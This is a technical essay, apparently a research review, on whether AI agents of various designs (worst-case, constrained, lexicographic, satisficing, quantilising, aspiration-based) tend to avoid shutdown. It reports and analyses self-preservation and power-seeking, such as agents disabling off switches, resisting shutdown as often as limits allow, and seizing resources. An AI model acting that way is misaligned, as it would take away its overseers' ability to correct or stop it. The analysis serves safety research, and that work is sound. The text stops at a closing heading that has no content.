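| Possible outcomes per survival option | 2 survival options | 10 survival options | 999 survival options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 27.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 57.3% | 23.1% |
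| 10 | 86.6% | 75.2% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 97.1% | 92.8% |

More survival options always make shutdown less common, but uncertainty greatly weakens the effect. When the number of survival options, n, is large, the share of shuffles in which the agent shuts down falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/m), where m is the number of possible outcomes per option. With ten possible outcomes per option, halving the share takes about 1,000 times as many options. With 999 survival options, the agent shuts down in most shuffles once each option has 11 possible outcomes.

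These figures assume that the values of an option's possible outcomes are unrelated. A robot that doesn't know which of two identical cups it will pick up faces two possible outcomes, but hardly any reward a designer would write distinguishes between them. An option whose possible outcomes are all worth nearly the same behaves like an option with one outcome. So m should count only the differences that matter to the reward, and a reward built from a few features may not have many.

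### Where the uncertainty lies

The example also assumes that the agent knows exactly what shutdown leads to, as it would if shutdown were a single terminal state. But an agent whose reward concerns the outside world may be just as unsure what happens there after it is shut down. Its operators might restart it, replace it with a different system or abandon the task.

If shutdown also leads to one of two outcomes, all three options have the same form. Each has the highest worst value equally often, so the agent again chooses shutdown in one third of the shuffles. If shutdown has two possible outcomes and each survival option has one known outcome, the agent chooses shutdown only when its two outcomes are the best two of the four, which happens in one sixth of the shuffles.

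| | Each of two survival options has one outcome | Each has two possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown has one outcome | 1/3 | 8/15 |
| Shutdown has two possible outcomes | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The theorem applies again when the uncertainty is symmetric. Suppose each option has a list of its outcomes in every possible environment. Symmetry means that a swap of outcome labels turns the lists for A into lists for part of B and leaves the full collection of lists unchanged, though it may reorder the environments. Relabeling an option and the rewards together then leaves the option's worst value unchanged, and n such swaps give an n-to-1 tendency by the same proof as before. This is also a derivation, and it requires symmetry in what the agent doesn't know as well as in what it can do.

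Economists reached a similar conclusion about when to give up an option. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, Miao and Wang (2004) study agents that plan for the worst of several probability distributions. In one example, a project costs 145, is worth 100 now, and gains or loses half its value in each of two periods. Both investors in the example discount future money heavily. The first thinks gains and losses are equally likely, and waits for two gains before investing. The second thinks the chance of a gain might be either one half or one quarter, and plans for the worst. This investor invests after a single gain, because waiting is worth less under the lower chance. At the start, the option to invest is worth 0.8 to the first investor and 0.25 to the second.

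Their model of a firm deciding whether to close is closer to the shutdown case. The firm can keep trading in the hope that profits improve, or leave for an outside opportunity. It gives its forecast of future profits weight 1 − ε and the worst case weight ε. The formula for when to close multiplies the value of waiting by 1 − ε, so more ambiguity about profits makes the firm close sooner. At ε = 1, waiting has no value. More ambiguity about the outside opportunity makes the firm stay open longer. If both kinds of ambiguity increase, either effect can be stronger.

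There is some evidence that people choose by the worst case. Izhakian and Yermack's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* found that executives hold their stock options longer when share prices are volatile but tend to exercise them earlier when ambiguity is high.

Pessimism that affects every option equally may not change the choice. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), an agent must sprint or crawl across a bridge. Crawling subtracts 20 from the agent's payoff and always reaches a goal worth 100. Sprinting subtracts 1 and reaches the goal if the bridge is benign, but leads to a fall worth −1,000 if it is adversarial. The agent sprints once it is about 98.3% confident that the bridge is benign. Making the agent more pessimistic lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so this threshold doesn't move. The threshold would move if one action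 were more ambiguous than the other.

### Learning before choosing

An agent that stays on has time to find out which environment it is in. Whether this helps an agent that chooses by the worst case depends on how the uncertainties about its options are connected.

In the 8/15 example, the uncertainties about the two survival options are independent, so both options could lead to their worse outcomes. Learning the outcomes before choosing wouldn't improve the agent's guarantee, because in the least favourable environment it would learn that both options had gone badly. Randomising doesn't help either. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) states that, in general, a randomised policy can't improve the worst case when the uncertainty about each action is independent of the rest, although it can when uncertainties about actions in the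 same state are linked.

Now suppose there are only two possible environments. In one, the first survival option leads to the apple and the second to the cherry. In the other, the fruits are swapped. An agent that must choose before learning which environment it is in can guarantee only the worse fruit, so it accepts death in four of the six ways to assign three distinct values to death, the apple and the cherry. If it can learn the environment first, it can guarantee the better fruit and accepts death in two of the six. Learning restores the ordinary two-to-one tendency because the agent can now guarantee either fruit, just as it can guarantee death.

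Grand-Clément works through a repeated version. One action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which. With a discount rate of 0.9, the best policy that ignores past results guarantees about 2.4. A policy that tries one action, then repeats it if the reward was 1 and switches if it was 0, guarantees about 4.3. This gain depends on one action always being good and the other always bad. If it is also possible that both actions lead to each state half the time, the agent may have nothing to learn.

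### Removing the bad possibilities

A worst-case agent might also change its environment rather than only observe it. If other people's interference could lead to bad outcomes, the agent can improve its worst-case outcome by preventing that interference. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that capable agents will need plans that work in an uncooperative world. They compare this to a chess player who takes control of the centre of the board before knowing how the game will develop. They call the ability to achieve a fixed goal in varied circumstances *goal robust power*, and distinguish it from control over resources that matter to people.

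Suppose that, in the 8/15 example, staying on lets the agent control which outcome each survival option leads to. It can then guarantee the best of the four outcomes, so it would accept shutdown only when shutdown beats all four, which happens in one fifth of the shuffles instead of 8/15.

But a worst-case agent also considers what happens if its attempt to gain control fails. Suppose failure would lead to a sixth outcome. The attempt guarantees only the lower of that outcome and the best of the other four. With t again the chance that an outcome beats shutdown, shutdown beats both ordinary survival options and the attempt with probability

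(1 − t)(1 − t²)² + t(1 − t)⁴.

The first term covers cases where failure is worth less than shutdown, and the second covers cases where failure is worth more than shutdown but the other four outcomes are worth less. Averaging over t gives 11/30 + 1/30 = 2/5. The option of a risky attempt at control therefore lowers the share of shuffles that favour shutdown from 53% to 40%. If control is certain, the share is 20%.

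Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced agent to want to survive until it achieves its goal, but they are unsure whether it would seize resources that people need. That depends on its goal, its abilities and whether easier plans are available. Seizing them becomes more likely if the agent sees people as a threat to its survival. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

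A designer can try to block such attempts by making the agent pessimistic about anything unfamiliar. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. Rather than exploring on its own, this version hands control to trusted mentors at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. The paper proves that the agent learns to do at least as well as the best mentor and never takes a simple unsafe action that the mentors would never take.

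The proof about unsafe actions doesn't depend on symmetry between outcomes, and shuffling the rewards can't make the agent take an action the guarantee rules out. If disabling an off switch counts as a simple unsafe action and no mentor would do it, the agent won't do it however its rewards are shuffled. But the agent also avoids irrecoverable states that its mentors avoid, and shutdown can be one of those, so whether it accepts shutdown may depend on whether its mentors would.

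## Agents that maximise one reward within fixed limits

Designers often give an agent one reward to maximise and fixed limits to stay within. For example, a delivery robot might have to be as fast as possible while keeping its average number of collisions below some figure. This limit stays the same whatever the robot's errand, which breaks the symmetry that the power-seeking theorems rely on. Limits also remove some options, so the tendency to keep options open depends on which ones remain.

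The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines it as an ordinary decision process with extra reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of a main reward r₀, but chooses only among policies whose expected total of each other reward rᵢ is at least a threshold θᵢ. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same definition covers upper limits on costs. The policies that satisfy all the limits form the *feasible set*.

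The result for joint shuffles applies if a shuffle moves the costs along with the main reward, because the agent's choice depends only on value vectors. If Pac-Man in the running example maximises the first reward but needs at least 3 on the second, he can't choose (10, 0). He chooses (4, 4), which has the higher first reward of the other two vectors. He therefore dies only in versions 5 and 6, where death has the vector (4, 4), so the two-to-one tendency towards survival holds.

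But designers seldom have such shuffles in mind. Giving the robot a different errand changes which places are worth reaching, but the same events still count as collisions. The case where the reward is shuffled and the limits stay fixed is therefore more important.

### Deleting the options that break a limit

An agent that obeys its limits never picks an infeasible option, so one can delete those options from A, B and C without changing what it does. The agent then chooses by a single expected reward from a shorter list, which is the case that Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13 covers. Applying the theorem to the shorter list gives a new result, which is a derivation and not in their paper:

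*Suppose at least one option satisfies the limits, and the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the expected main reward of the feasible options. If the feasible part of B contains n copies of the feasible part of A, through swaps that leave the feasible set unchanged, then in every orbit of the main reward at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A.*

The swaps can exchange feasible options with different costs, because the agent ignores differences in cost within the limit. They would have to preserve the costs if the agent instead added a fixed reward to the shuffled one.

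For example, suppose Pac-Man must pick a single outcome. The second reward is always 10 for death, 0 for the apple and 4 for the cherry, while the main reward can assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in any order.

| Limit on the second reward | Feasible outcomes | Versions favouring survival | Versions favouring death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Death, apple, cherry | 4 | 2 |
| At least 3 | Death, cherry | 3 | 3 |
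| At least 5 | Death | 0 | 6 |
| At most 5 | Apple, cherry | 6 | 0 |

A minimum of 3 removes the apple. The feasible part of B then contains only one copy of {death}, and death and the cherry each have the higher main reward in three versions. A minimum of 5 also removes the cherry, so only death is left and the main reward no longer matters. A maximum of 5 removes death instead, so Pac-Man survives even when death has a main reward of 10.

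In larger environments, a limit has to remove nearly every way of staying on before it makes much difference. With 999 fruits and one ghost, the tendency towards survival is 999-to-one. A limit that rules out 990 of the fruits still leaves a tendency of nine-to-one, and one that leaves only a single fruit still gives an even split.

Limits can also strengthen the tendency. If an agent has two ways to shut down and four ways to carry on, all with certain outcomes, a maximiser carries on in two thirds of the shuffles. Ruling out one of the ways to shut down raises this to four fifths. A designer might impose that limit for an unrelated reason, such as protecting data that an abrupt shutdown would destroy.

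### Limits on averages

The limits in a constrained decision process apply to expected totals, so the best policy may have to randomise, as it does for the foraging animal with a risk budget. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) explains that the usual step-by-step method for solving decision processes can then fail, although linear programming still finds an optimal policy.

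Suppose the main reward is 5 for death, 10 for the apple and 0 for the cherry, and the second reward must average at least 3. Death gives 10 on the second reward and the apple gives 0, so always choosing the apple would break the limit. If Pac-Man chooses death 30% of the time and the apple 70% of the time, he averages exactly 3 on the second reward and 8.5 on the main one. The best single outcome that meets the limit is death, which gives only 5 on the main reward.

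The next table repeats the example for an agent that may randomise. A version favours survival if the agent is more likely to survive than to die.

| Limit on the second reward | Survival / death / tied, if randomising | Average chance of death, single outcome | Average chance of death, if randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 2 / 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Average at least 3 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 50% | 43% |
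| Average at least 5 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 100% | 56% |
| Average at most 5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 0% | 11% |

Randomising weakens the effect of every limit in the table. With a minimum of 3, it restores the two-to-one count. With a maximum of 5, an agent that would otherwise never die occasionally does. A designer who limits how often a system resists shutdown *on average* should likewise expect that, if resisting increases its reward, the system will resist as often as the limit allows, in the situations where resisting increases its reward most.

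The feasible-set result guarantees less here, because the swaps must leave the set of feasible *mixtures* unchanged. If an agent can mix all the outcomes freely, and some break a limit while others satisfy it with room to spare, swapped outcomes must have exactly the same cost. (This is also a derivation.) In the example, no such swap exchanges death with a fruit, so the two-to-one count under a minimum of 3 comes from these particular numbers. If the minimum is above 7, the agent is more likely to die than to survive in all six versions.

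These agents need to randomise only a little. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that if M constraints can be satisfied, some optimal policy that depends only on the current state uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows similarly that, for long-run averages, an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. Pac-Man has one constraint, so he never needs to mix more than two outcomes.

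A limit on an average also links situations that would otherwise be separate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with a left state and a right state, in which only the first step counts and the constrained reward must average at least 0. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on the constrained one. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and staying on the right earns 1 on both.

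If the agent always starts on the left, it can never move. If it starts on the left 80% of the time, its best policy is to move in a quarter of those cases, because the gains from starting on the right offset the losses. If it starts on each side equally often, it can always move. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting point, but here the best action on the left depends on how often the agent starts on the right. We therefore can't predict from a situation alone whether a constrained agent will keep its options open there.

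### Replacing a limit with a price

A common way to handle a limit is to have the agent maximise its main reward minus λ times the limited quantity, where λ is a weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*. In the Pac-Man example, the limit is a minimum, so the agent instead gets a bonus of λ for each unit of the second reward.

The agent now has a single utility function, but shuffling the main reward rearranges only part of it, so the result for fixed weights doesn't apply. With no bonus, death is optimal in two of the six versions. As the bonus rises, it becomes optimal in the other four, one each at λ = 1/2, 5/6, 1 and 5/3, and above 5/3 the agent dies in all six.

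These figures depend on the size of the main reward. If its values are 1,000, 500 and 0 instead of 10, 5 and 0, a bonus of 2 per unit is too small to change any choice, and the two-to-one tendency returns. A limit, by contrast, rules out infeasible options however large their main reward is.

The right multiplier also varies between versions. With a minimum of 3, if the main reward is 5 for death, 10 for the apple and 0 for the cherry, the multiplier is 1/2, which makes death and the apple tie at 10. If death is worth 0, the apple 10 and the cherry 5, the multiplier is 1. In the other four versions, the multiplier is 0 because the outcome with the highest main reward already satisfies the limit.

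Even the right penalty isn't enough to reproduce the limit. When it makes death and the apple equally rewarding, every mixture of them is optimal, including always choosing the apple, which breaks the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

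Learning algorithms therefore adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below it. The post argues that the penalty must change much faster than the policy, and that nearly all papers using two learning speeds do the reverse. When the post simulates these reversed speeds, the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. In the maze, Pac-Man would alternate between always dying and always taking the apple instead of settling on a 30% chance of death.

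### When nothing is feasible

Limits can conflict with each other or with the environment, so that no policy satisfies them all. The post shows that it is NP-hard to check whether any policy that never randomises satisfies the limits, so no known method does this quickly in every case. The definition of a constrained decision process doesn't specify what an agent should do if no policy qualifies. The algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) returns "infeasible" in that case.

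A deployed agent has to do something, and its fallback then determines the tendency. Suppose Pac-Man needs at least 12 on the second reward, which no outcome provides. Three fallbacks give three different results:

| Fallback | Versions favouring survival | Versions favouring death |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the limit | 4 | 2 |
| Get as close to the limit as possible | 0 | 6 |
| Take the apple | 6 | 0 |

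Skalse and Abate's ConSat rule uses the second fallback, since it maximises the constrained reward whenever no policy reaches the threshold. An agent with an adjustable penalty for breaking the limit behaves in much the same way, because the penalty keeps rising while the agent breaks the limit, until the fixed part of its utility outweighs the main reward. In both cases, shuffling the main reward has no effect, and whether the agent accepts shutdown depends on whether shutdown comes closest to satisfying the limit.

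### Requiring the agent to keep its options open

The power-seeking theorems predict that agents will tend to keep their options open, and some constraints require them to. Skalse and Abate discuss *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to remain able to return but not to actually do so.

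Suppose a cleaning robot starts at its charging dock and has this instruction as a strict limit. The limit rules out falling down the stairs, as the designer intended. If shutdown is a terminal state, the limit rules that out too, so the robot avoids shutdown under every main reward, not just most of them. No counting argument is needed, because the instruction directly requires this behaviour.

The result changes if operators can restart the robot. The robot may then return to its dock after a shutdown, so the limit may permit shutdown. Skalse and Abate define modal rewards as depending on the environment's transition function, the rule for which states can follow which. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as a given modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment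 makes no difference to the ranking. The same instruction can therefore forbid shutdown in a simulator with no restart and allow it in a building where people can switch the robot back on.

They also describe a softer version, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it can't return. Because the −1 is a penalty rather than a fixed limit, a large enough reward for shutdown can outweigh it.

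Skalse and Abate suggest modal tasks partly for safety. A robot that avoids states from which an accident could quickly follow has a margin for error if its training simulator was inaccurate. They connect this idea to research on avoiding side effects, which often involves penalising agents for changes they can't reverse. Such a penalty will also apply to shutdown unless the designer makes an exception for it.

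### Limits on actions

A designer can also forbid actions instead of outcomes. If the main reward depends only on where the agent ends up, a ban matters only when it makes an outcome unreachable. If Pac-Man is forbidden to go right, the only outcome left is death. But if two buttons both take him right, forbidding one changes nothing. Similarly, banning one method of disabling an off switch doesn't weaken the tendency if another method leads to the same outcomes.

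Action limits have a different effect if the utility function covers full histories of actions and observations. With such a utility function, optimal agents in a deterministic game have no tendency to survive or to die. Suppose a game lasts for three presses, each of one of two buttons, and the first press decides whether Pac-Man lives. Presses after his death still count, so four histories begin with death and four with survival. If eight different utilities are shuffled among these histories, the best history begins with survival in exactly half of the shuffles.

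A limit can create a tendency in either direction by removing histories from one side. The following cases are derivations from the feasible-set result.

| Limit | Histories that begin with survival | Histories that begin with death | Share of shuffles in which Pac-Man survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only one button allowed on the second press while alive | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Only one button allowed on each press after death | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

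The second row shows how rules for a running agent can make shutdown more common. Each rule removes some ways of staying on, while a switched-off agent can't break any of them. This happens only because the utility function distinguishes between button presses that have no effect.

### Strict priority

Ranking objectives is closely related to setting limits. If a LexMax agent's first objective is fixed, the options that tie for best on it serve as the feasible set, so the feasible-set result applies to the second objective.

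Suppose we fix Pac-Man's first objective and shuffle the second objective's values among the outcomes. If the first objective gives 10 to death, 0 to the apple and 4 to the cherry, he always dies. If it gives 10 to both death and the cherry, he dies and survives equally often. If it gives all three outcomes the same value, the full two-to-one tendency towards survival returns.

The tie on the first objective has to be exact. If death is worth 10 on that objective and the cherry 9.99, Pac-Man dies in all six versions, however much better the cherry is on the second. Learned objectives rarely produce exact ties, so small errors in the first objective could determine the choice between options the designer meant to treat as equal. Each error affects a particular outcome, so the errors could consistently favour or oppose shutdown.

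An agent can avoid this problem by treating every value above a threshold c as equally good. If it caps each policy's total on the first objective at c and then applies LexMax, it behaves like a ConSat agent, except that it also uses the second objective to break ties below c. The first objective then acts as a limit instead of a strict priority, so the agent has more policies to choose from when it maximises the second.

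### Ranked safety objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses ranked objectives to design an assistant that accepts correction. The objectives, in order, are deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. In the basic model, the assistant has three choices. It can act at once, which disables its off switch; wait for a person to approve the action or switch the assistant off; or switch itself off. The first objective gives 1 for waiting and −1 for the other two choices.

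The assistant maximises a weighted sum with weights α₁ to α₅, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁ and loses at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2Bα₅ on the task, where B is the largest absolute value the task reward can take. Switch access adds no loss because, according to the theorem, waiting leaves it intact. The weights are far enough apart that 2α₁ exceeds the total of these losses. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy therefore waits.

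Shuffling the task reward leaves its largest size unchanged, so if one version stays within B, the whole orbit does, and the assistant still waits in every version. The power-seeking theorems don't apply to the choice between waiting and acting because the objective that decides it is fixed and refers to an action by name.

The task reward can still influence which plans the assistant proposes. Among proposals that tie on the four safety objectives, the usual tendency to keep options open can return. The task reward can also affect the choice between near-ties because the objectives are added together, so the assistant may accept a loss of less than 2Bα₅/α₄ on the low-impact score if it gains enough task reward.

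For a single round, Nayebi also shows that if the assistant learns its objectives and plans imperfectly, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The version for many rounds has a much more restrictive condition. It requires each of three safety margins to be larger than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate. One of those margins is always smaller than α₄. The sum in brackets is always larger than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. Skalse and Abate note that practitioners typically use 0.9 or more.

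Widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, can't satisfy the condition, because the larger weights also increase the sum in brackets. As stated, the theorem for many rounds covers only assistants for which a reward two steps away counts for little more than 1% of an immediate one.

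## Agents that only have to meet thresholds

Some agents don't maximise anything and accept any option that meets a threshold on every reward. This appeals to designers because an agent that already has enough gains nothing by going to extremes. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of agents that gather a shared resource, where a threshold could stop each one from taking more than it needs. But several options often meet every threshold, so an agent's tendency to keep its options open depends largely on how it chooses among them.

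### Picking at random from what passes

Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks uniformly at random among the lotteries that reach its threshold. The table extends the earlier result for a threshold of 3 to other thresholds, using the same definition and utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

| Threshold | Outcomes that pass | Favours survival | Favours death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
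| 3 | Two | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | One | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | None | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The agent chooses at random with a threshold of 0 and behaves exactly like a maximiser with a threshold of 7. In the first three rows, its average chance of death is one third. In the last row, the definition gives every option probability zero, so a real agent would need a fallback.

The result for joint shuffles extends this to any number of thresholds, because the agent's choice still depends only on value vectors. The next table applies that result to the running example, where Pac-Man must pick one outcome and the vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The counts in the table are derivations.

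| Minimum on each reward | Vectors that pass | Favours survival | Favours death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | All three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 10) and (4, 4) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | (4, 4) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | None | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For an agent with only one reward, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests a utility that falls once the agent has received enough. That doesn't remove the tendency either. If 5 is the ideal amount and both 10 and 0 are worse, the agent picks whichever outcome gives a reward of 5, so it dies in the two versions where that outcome is death and survives in the other four.

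### Random outcomes and random moves

The satisficer's tendency depends on its choosing among acceptable outcomes rather than among moves. It chooses uniformly, but the proof needs only a rule that ignores labels, so an agent that always took the lowest-valued acceptable outcome would also have a two-to-one tendency. An agent that chooses uniformly among outcomes has to know which ones it can reach, pick one, and then carry out a plan to get there. Choosing moves at random requires none of this and leads to very different results.

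Suppose Pac-Man must pass ten junctions, each with two buttons, one of which sends him into a ghost. If he passes them all, he can finish in any of 1,000 places. All deaths count as a single outcome, and every outcome meets the threshold. If he picks an outcome at random and steers towards it, he dies in one game in 1,001 on average, but if he presses buttons at random, he gets past all ten junctions in only one game in 1,024.

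Turner's explanation is that most outcomes require survival, but few button sequences lead to it. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable button sequences will therefore nearly always die in this maze if death is acceptable. If death falls below its threshold and at least one final location meets it, the satisficer always survives.

### Taking the first acceptable option

Psychologists and economists usually use "satisficing" to mean a different procedure. In the standard definition, as *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes it, the agent searches until it finds an option above its aspiration level, then keeps choosing that option, so it doesn't have to examine them all. If no option passes, the agent in that paper's model picks one at random.

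If the agent searches in random order, each acceptable option is equally likely to come up first, so the result is the same as choosing uniformly among them. A fixed order can reverse that result. Suppose Pac-Man has a threshold of 3 and always considers death first. Death passes whenever it is worth 10 or 5, so he dies in four of the six versions. If he considers the two fruits first, he survives in all six, because at least one fruit always passes.

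Adding more fruit doesn't help the agent that considers death first. Suppose there are 999 fruits and one ghost, and half of the 1,000 values meet the threshold. Death has an acceptable value in half of all shuffles, and the agent chooses it in all of those, while a satisficer that picks uniformly among acceptable options dies once in 1,000 shuffles on average. This is also a derivation. The order of consideration matters less as the threshold rises, and it makes no difference once only one option passes.

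Real search orders are unlikely to be random. An agent will tend to find plans that are simple, familiar or close to what it is already doing before elaborate ones. If its first idea is usually to carry on with its current task, this order makes it more likely to stay on. But if disabling an off switch takes a long and unusual plan, the agent may find something acceptable before it considers that plan.

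A default is the first option an agent considers. When an agent keeps its default unless another option dominates it, adding independent rewards makes the default harder to replace. Adding thresholds has the opposite effect, because the default has to meet all of them. Suppose half the values of each reward meet its threshold and each reward is shuffled separately. With one threshold, a default of death passes in half of the shuffled versions. With three thresholds it passes in an eighth of them, and with ten in about one in 1,000.

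### Imitators and quantilisers

An agent that only copies human behaviour doesn't respond to a reward function, so shuffling the reward doesn't change its behaviour. For this reason, Turner regards imitation as less likely to encourage catastrophic behaviour. But an imitator has whatever tendencies its examples have. People who play Pac-Man avoid the ghosts, so an agent that copies them survives under every utility function, even one that rewards dying.

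Quantilisers can combine a reward with a starting point of this kind, since the base distribution they draw from might describe how people behave. Turner and Tadepalli's proof assumes a uniform base because a swap moves utilities between outcomes but doesn't move the base probabilities. This makes the base a fixed objective in the sense used earlier. The proof still works for some uneven bases, but only if applying any of the n swaps to the base probabilities would leave them unchanged. In Pac-Man, this requires death and both fruits to have equal base probability.

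The table shows a quantiliser that draws from the top half of three different bases. The two fruits share the remaining base probability equally.

| Base probability of death | Chance of death if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Versions favouring survival / death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 6 / 0 |
| 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 4 / 2 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 0 / 6 |

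To see how the last row works, suppose death is worth 0. The two fruits rank highest, but together they have only 20% of the base probability. The other 30% needed to make up the top half comes entirely from death, so death makes up three fifths of the half from which the agent draws.

A quantiliser that draws from the top fraction q can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If one in 10,000 plans in the base disables an off switch, an agent that draws from the top 1% disables it at most 1% of the time, however its utilities are shuffled. This protection depends on the base, and a uniform base over outcomes offers little of it if most outcomes require the agent to stay on.

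### Aiming for a region

A more elaborate design comes from SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with several evaluation metrics, such as apples bought, oranges bought and money spent. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, a convex region in which the expected totals must fall, and more of any metric isn't assumed to be better. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each allows any mix of apples and oranges that adds up to ten, at a total cost of up to ten euros.

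The agent first needs to know which totals it can achieve. From any state, the expected totals of all possible policies form a convex set, which may have very many corners. Dima and colleagues therefore approximate it with a *simplex*, the simplest solid shape in a given number of dimensions. A simplex is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. With d metrics, it has d + 1 corners, each given by the expected totals of one reference policy. The agent can achieve any point inside the simplex by mixing those policies.

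At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely from everything available, and one more for each corner of the simplex, chosen to pull the totals towards that corner.
2. For each candidate, it slides the aspiration region towards the totals it could still achieve after that action, and shrinks the region if it doesn't fit.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of these regions inside the original one, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
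4. It draws an action, observes the next state, and adjusts the region again to fit what is achievable from there.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* works through a simpler version with one metric. A household robot should buy 2.5 apples on average. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. If its candidate actions are walking to the market and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If it takes public transport instead, it reaches the market in time with probability only 2/3. It then aims for an average of 3.75 apples whenever it gets there, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise.

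Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall inside the aspiration region if the region is achievable, the agent's model of the world is correct, the environment is finite, and the agent never returns to a state it has left. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. But the guarantee covers only averages, so the totals from a single run can fall outside the region. For example, a robot can average 2.5 apples by bringing home two on some trips and three on others.

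A cruder agent could give the same guarantee by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising the metric throughout. *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that such an agent, asked to restore the Earth's average temperature, might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The safety of the design therefore depends on how the agent chooses among the policies that meet the aspiration.

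The running example shows how much freedom thresholds can leave an agent. Suppose the expected value of each reward must lie between 3 and 5. In versions 1 to 4, Pac-Man can meet this aspiration with any chance of death from zero to one half. He can take the fruit worth (4, 4), toss a fair coin between death and the other fruit, or mix these two plans. In versions 5 and 6, death is worth (4, 4) and a fair coin toss between the fruits gives (5, 5), so he can meet the aspiration with any chance of death from zero to one. An agent that prefers survival among acceptable plans never dies, while one that prefers death always dies in versions 5 and 6 and dies half the time in the other four.

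### Using the freedom to give up options

Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing the free candidate. One is closeness to a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people. Another, which they relate loosely to power-seeking, is *disordering potential*. This measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Formally, it is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the future course of events. From a state s that isn't terminal, it is

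H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions and H(s, a) is the potential after action a. A terminal state has a potential of zero.

If each action has only one possible result, exp(H), where H is the disordering potential, is the number of action sequences still available, because each state's count is the sum of its successors' counts. A criterion that penalises disordering potential therefore penalises keeping options open. Suppose that going left leads to death, going right leads to a choice of 999 fruits, and both moves can meet the aspiration. The potential is 0 on the left and log 999 on the right, so the criterion favours going left.

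Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any such criterion. They suggest choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−βH), where β sets how strongly the criterion counts. Going left is then 999 times as likely as going right if β is 1, and about 32 times as likely if β is one half. When β is 1, the number of options that gave a maximiser a 999-to-one tendency to survive lowers the odds of survival by the same factor.

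The criterion won't always favour shutdown, because it also counts unpredictability that comes from the environment, including other people. If shutting down would leave the world unpredictable and staying on would let the agent make it more orderly, the criterion could favour staying on. An agent might even lower its score by restricting what people can do.

No experiment in the paper tests whether these agents keep their options open. The main simulations measure how many attempts it takes to find suitable reference policies. In 1,000 random environments for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the average number of attempts stayed below 2d + 1. A video of one run on a five-by-five grid illustrates how the aspiration region changes. Work on learning such behaviour by trial and error is also at an early stage. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports promising results on simple problems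 with a single repeated choice, but not in more complex settings.

### Why both sides can be right

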